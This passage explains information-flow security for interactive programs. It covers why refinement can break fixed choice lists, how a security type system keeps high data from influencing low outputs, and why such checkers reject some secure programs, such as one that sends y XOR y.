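Fixing the lists in advance does not cover every refinement. The program that copies High's bit makes its choice after it reads the bit, so it does not follow any list written before High typed. Developers who implement a choice this way have written a new program and need to repeat the check.

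O'Neill and colleagues use a type system to make such checks practical. It adapts earlier work by Volpano, Smith and Irvine, in which each variable has a security level and the compiler checks that high data cannot influence low data. This rules out copying a high variable into a low one, and sending Low a message in only one branch of a decision that depends on high data. They prove that every program the type system accepts satisfies their security conditions. The type system can also work out the labels on choices automatically.

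A type checker examines the program's text instead of searching its states, so it also works when variables can hold any whole number. But like the search for an unwinding relation, it rejects some secure programs. For example, a checker that tracks only where data comes from will reject a program that reads y from High and sends y XOR y to Low, even though Low always receives 0.
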